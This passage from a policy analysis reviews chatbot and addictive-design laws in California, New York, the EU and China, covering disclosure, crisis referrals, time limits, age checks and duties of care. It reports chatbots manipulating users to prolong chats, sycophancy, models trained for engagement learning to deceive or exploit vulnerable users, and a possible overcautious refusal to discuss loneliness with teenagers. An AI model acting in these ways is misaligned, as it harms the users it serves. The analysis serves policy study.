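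| Rule | What it acts on | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Chatbot disclosure, breaks, suicide protocols | In force since January 2026 |
| New York companion law | Chatbot disclosure, suicide protocols | In force since November 2025 |
| California SB 1119 | Children's use of chatbots and what chatbots say to them | Signed; main duties start in July 2027 |
| California SB 976 | Personalised feeds for under-18s | A judge refused in August to block the feed rules |
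| California AB 1709 | Addictive features for under-16s | Due in January 2027; companies are suing |
| New York SAFE for Kids Act | Personalised feeds for under-18s | Signed in 2024; starts 180 days after final rules |
| US Addictive Design Act | Chatbot features for minors | Introduced in July 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Harmful manipulation | Applies since February 2025 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Risks from very large platforms | In force; preliminary finding against TikTok |
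| EU Digital Fairness Act | Deceptive and addictive design | Proposed in November 2026 |

Most of the American rules protect only minors, partly for political reasons. A White House executive order discouraged states from passing onerous AI laws but made an exception for child safety, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, the technology commission of Virginia's legislature. By the end of July, 16 states had passed chatbot laws.

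### Disclosure and crisis referrals

SB 243 requires a companion app to disclose that it is AI if a reasonable person might take it for a human. New York's law requires a notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. In *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, Mills (2026) reports that the EU AI Act's disclosure rule is now in effect and also mentions Connecticut's SB 5, which focuses on protecting minors.

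Notices reminding people that they are talking to software are meant to make them less inclined to trust it or grow attached to it. The evidence for this is weak. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial knew they were talking to an AI, but they still became sadder each week when the conversations ended. The Belgian man who talked to Eliza on Chai's app presumably knew it was a chatbot. A notice might do more for someone whose chatbot claims to be sentient, though what the chatbot writes next may weaken its effect.

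Both state laws also require a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts, which addresses the most serious cases more directly. But a referral may not be enough. OpenAI says ChatGPT urged Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times.

California's SB 1119, which legislators named "Adam's Law" after him, goes further for children. If a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires the company either to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or to give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. The company can therefore choose the crisis line and not tell the parents, unless it learns that the child has died or seriously self-harmed. This is weaker than the requirement Lecher describes, which is that companies will have to alert parents to a threat of self-harm.

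### Breaks and time limits

SB 243 also requires periodic reminders for minors to take a break, according to the summary in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). The reminders come every three hours, but Character.AI's users reportedly average 75 minutes a day, so a typical user would never see one. Meta's settlement with the states requires a prompt after 15 minutes.

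SB 1119 replaces the reminder with default limits of one hour per session and two hours per day. It also turns off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. The new limits start on 1 July 2027, but the part of the act that deletes SB 243's duties towards minors has no start date of its own. California statutes normally take effect on 1 January, so apparently neither the old duties nor the new limits will apply for six months.

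The two-hour limit covers all of one company's chatbots together, but a child who reaches it can open another company's app. Turning off notifications may matter more, because it stops an app from sending a child messages like the jealous ones that Chen and Hiniker's interviewees received.

Time spent in useful conversations also counts. California defines a companion chatbot by its capabilities, including meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over several conversations. ChatGPT probably qualifies, so an hour of chemistry revision may count the same as an hour of role-play. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues against regulating time limits and prefers good parental controls. Ambrose writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank.

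SB 1119 goes some way towards that position by letting parents adjust every default. But if no parent has linked an account, nobody can change the defaults. A 17-year-old whose parents ignore the emails, or who wants to talk about her parents, cannot get a second hour.

### Can a list of features catch a trained model?

Representative Becca Balint of Vermont introduced the federal Addictive Design Act in July 2026. It would stop companies from giving minors access to chatbots with features known to increase addiction, compulsive use or unhealthy attachment. IANS's *US Bill Targets Addictive AI Chatbots for Minors* (2026) lists the features it identifies:

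- typing bubbles and avatars
- storing and using personal information from earlier conversations
- requiring more engagement or payment to continue a conversation
- letting a conversation run for more than two hours
- impersonating a real person.

Companies could have to pay up to $5,000 for each affected minor. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

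This list would not have covered the main thing Chai did in 2023 to increase engagement, which was to choose the reply most likely to keep the user talking. Doing that requires no avatar, typing bubble or memory of earlier chats. Most of Chai's conversations were also far too short for a two-hour limit to matter. However, a maths tutor with a cartoon owl and a typing bubble would have two of the listed features.

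Memory is a less obvious case. It had little effect in Kirk and colleagues' trial, but it can supply the kind of user profile that helped Williams and colleagues' model identify vulnerable people.

The bill's broader wording, about features "known to increase" addiction, could cover a trained model if someone can show that the training increases addiction. The companies have the best evidence of this in their A/B tests. Balint's bill would require them to give relevant data to researchers it funds, with penalties of up to $10 million for refusing. This requirement might be more useful than the list.

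SB 1119 instead lists things a chatbot might say or do. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop it from:

- discouraging a child from taking breaks, or suggesting the child needs to return frequently
- claiming to be human, sentient or capable of emotion
- expressing romantic interest, or claiming to understand the child through a special relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
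- using praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context".

These rules cover much more. A companion chatbot that answers a child's goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!" breaks at least two of them. It is less clear whether "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" breaks any, though in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment that message kept people chatting longest. A chatbot that ends every reply with an interested question seems to break none.

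A model trained to lengthen conversations will tend to use whatever tactics the list still allows. Similarly, when Williams and colleagues filtered out false booking confirmations, their model learned to talk people out of travelling. Applying the rule on flattery also requires a human or automated judge, and in Huang and colleagues' study, small changes in wording reversed many verdicts on engagement hooks.

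No item on either list forbids rewarding a model for engagement. The first version of SB 243 came closer by requiring companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging more use, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

SB 1119's privacy rules may indirectly restrict such training. Under them, a company may use a child's personal information from the chatbot only where necessary for a few purposes, such as providing or maintaining a product the child requested. Training a reward model on children's chats to make children talk longer is hard to justify as necessary for that purpose. But a company could argue that maintaining a product includes improving it, or could remove identifying details from the chats before training. It could also train on adults' chats and give children the resulting chatbot.

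### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The act would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and add a blacklist of deceptive designs that are always unfair. The Commission could close some gaps by extending the blacklist without new legislation, and could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

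The proposed ban would apply to any business with an online interface. The existing EU ban on such designs covers only online platforms, so the proposal could extend to a companion app that hosts no posts. A court may need to settle whether a chatbot's own words count as part of its interface.

The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act would let people turn off addictive features (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and the KIDS Act, another recent Commission proposal, are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions. The Digital Fairness Act would apply 12 months after entering into force.

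An off switch lets people who like a feature keep it, but many people will never use the switch. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, credits the Commission with years of serious effort but objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that the proposal leaves too much work to users. Allcott and colleagues, who guided people through setting limits, also expected that simply offering the feature would have less effect. Turning the features off by default and letting people turn them on would leave users just as free to choose, and would probably change far more people's use.

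### Personalised feeds for minors

California's SB 976 and New York's SAFE for Kids Act both require parental consent before a company shows a minor an "addictive feed". California defines this as a feed that selects or ranks users' posts "based, in whole or in part, on information provided by the user" or associated with the user's device. Showing posts because the user followed an account or searched for something doesn't by itself make a feed addictive. Parents can also limit time in such feeds, and the company must set the limit to one hour a day by default.

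These rules target cases like that of K.G.M., who won the Los Angeles verdict. They would not address Facebook's 2018 change to its ranking weights, which mostly affected what adults saw.

The definition is easy to apply because it does not depend on the feed's purpose. Unless a teenager had expressly asked for posts to be ranked that way, a feed that ranked them by the teenager's predicted satisfaction a month later would be as "addictive" as one that maximised viewing time, and the company would need parental consent to provide it.

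The definition also covers only media "generated or shared by users". If a company's own model made every clip in a feed, the company could argue that the law didn't apply. Most chatbot replies would fall outside the definition for the same reason.

Meta, TikTok and Google argue that the feed rules violate the First Amendment. TikTok compared them to telling a newspaper which articles to present, according to Courthouse News. Judge Edward Davila of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in his *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The companies said that by recommending a post, they tell users that they will find it interesting. Davila found that predictive algorithms' selection of posts is "divorced from any understanding of the underlying content", so the feed merely reflects the user's own interests.

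That reasoning may become less persuasive as ranking systems change. A language model now processes every public post in Instagram's main feed, so Meta could argue that its ranking does involve an understanding of content. Davila could answer that the system still uses this understanding mainly to predict reactions. A feed that demoted posts for being hostile would be more like a newspaper editor's work, and so would have a better claim to protection.

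The ruling is also preliminary. In 2024 the same court blocked another part of SB 976, which limited notifications at certain hours. Meta has since accepted similar limits in its settlement.

AB 1709, from the September package, goes further than SB 976. Even with parental consent, companies must remove addictive features such as autoplay for users under 16 or keep them off the platform. Meta, TikTok and Google sued in federal court before the law took effect, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court*. They rely on the First Amendment and Section 230, according to Law360's *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship*.

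Privacy and free-speech groups are divided on the law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation says it defines addictive features so broadly that it amounts to a ban on social media for under-16s, and would cut them off from essential information. By contrast, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) praised legislators for turning what began as a complete ban into a rule about design. The disagreement depends partly on whether companies would offer an app without those features. Adults with a nearly chronological Facebook feed used Facebook 20% less, which suggests that it keeps most of its appeal with such a feed.

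### Age checks

Until the end of 2026, SB 976's rules for minors apply only when a company has actual knowledge of a user's age, which gives companies a reason not to ask. From January 2027, companies must follow the attorney general's rules for assessing age.

Ambrose opposes age checks on all users because they force companies to collect more personal information, including from adults. Someone who wants to ask a chatbot about his drinking may reasonably not want to show identification first. Ambrose proposes that parents switch on a "child flag" when they set up a device, to signal to apps that the user is underage.

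California's approach for chatbots is closer to this than the dispute suggests. Under SB 1119, a company first asks the phone's operating system or app store for the user's age bracket, which is based on the age someone entered when setting up the account and requires no document. This has the same weakness as Ambrose's flag, since a child who sets up her own phone can enter any age.

Companies can also skip the check and treat everyone as a child, which limits even adults to one-hour sessions until the company actually knows they are not children. Balint's bill would also protect privacy by requiring companies to delete age-check data within 24 hours. Mills reports that Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker €5 million, partly for inadequate age verification.

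Even a perfect age check would leave out many of the known cases. The Belgian Chai user and the New York accountant who thought he was living in a simulation were both adults, and JCOTS found documented emotional harm among both adults and minors. Legislators can more easily justify limits on children because the charge of paternalism carries less weight, but that doesn't show whether most of the harm is to children or adults.

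### Bans on manipulation and on addictive goals

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act protects adults too. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts people's behaviour, appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

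The ban applies whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect. This matters for trained models because a company that rewards a model for gaining human approval can unintentionally train it to manipulate people. In its guidelines on the ban, the Commission recognises that a system can learn manipulative techniques through training on human feedback.

Because the article requires significant harm, it is a poor fit for everyday engagement-seeking. A goodbye trick that keeps someone for 80 seconds is manipulative but hardly causes significant harm, though hundreds of such delays might, if a regulator could count them together. A chatbot that encouraged a gambler to keep betting, as in Williams and colleagues' simulation, would be a much stronger case. A separate ban covers exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability, or social or economic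 situation. It doesn't list gullibility, the trait Williams and colleagues' model picked out in users.

In December 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. The draft would prohibit providers from having design goals of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing addiction. Providers would also have to prompt users to pause after two continuous hours and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to minors.

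The draft also has the clearest rule against the farewell tactics. A companion service must not obstruct a user who wants to leave, and must stop promptly when the user asks to exit by pressing a button or typing a keyword. This is the easiest rule here to test, since anyone can type a goodbye and see how the service responds.

The ban on addictive goals is harder to enforce. Chai's stated goal was engagement, and it believed engaged users were happy. A regulator would need to decide that rewarding longer conversations counts as aiming to induce addiction, whatever the company calls it. A regulator with wide discretion can do that quickly, but that discretion leaves companies unsure what is allowed.

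### Duties of care

A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, but doesn't specify the precautions. If ending chatbot replies with a question turns out to hurt lonely teenagers, the company has to address the practice even though the law doesn't list it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues that Congress should require American chatbot companies to test for risks to minors and make the results public. No federal law specifically requires such testing, and companies can abandon voluntary promises when business suffers. The advocacy group says large AI companies have kept only about half of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023.

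OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it released its April 2025 update, although it already knew about the risk. Under a duty of care, the lack of a test would itself have been evidence against the company. But a duty that covered only minors would not have helped the adults who used that version.

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to users' mental health. In February 2026, two years after opening its case against TikTok, the European Commission preliminarily found that the app's addictive design breached the act, citing features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and personalised recommendations. TikTok can respond before any final decision.

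An earlier version of California's SB 1119 would have imposed a duty of care, requiring companies to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of certain harms to minors. It would also have let families seek punitive damages. Successive summaries published by CalMatters (2026) show that the final act omits both provisions. Companies must still assess the risks before releasing a new model and take measures that "reasonably mitigate" any they identify. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, and families can sue for actual damages. Larger companies will also need independent audits, the first by 2029.

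Under the final act, psychological harm counts for these assessments only if it is severe and foreseeable for "a reasonable child". A company could therefore assess a model like Williams and colleagues', which targeted only vulnerable users, conclude that a reasonable child would be fine, and miss the children most at risk.

Critics of a duty of care usually object that nobody knows in advance what it requires. Ambrose criticises chatbot bills for defining harm vaguely, relying on an "online addiction" narrative and scapegoating sycophancy. She has a point about the evidence, since even JCOTS, which recommends legislation, found little proof that particular design features cause harm across the population. The major trials of attachment to chatbots used adult participants, so they are weak evidence of how a 14-year-old would respond.

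Sycophancy is a poor example of scapegoating, though, since OpenAI withdrew a model over it. Companies are also partly responsible for the lack of evidence, because they run the relevant experiments and publish few of them. JCOTS therefore recommends requiring companies to disclose more and reviewing each law's effects after it passes.

A vague duty of care can also hurt people who benefit from chatbots. The safest legal course for a company may be to stop its chatbot from discussing loneliness with anyone under 18, because parents couldn't sue over a refusal and incident reports wouldn't include teenagers who had nobody else to talk to. Newsom vetoed a stricter chatbot bill in 2025 for a related reason, saying it could effectively ban children from using the technology. A duty of care would be less likely to have this result if the required tests also counted what children lose when a chatbot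 refuses to talk to them.
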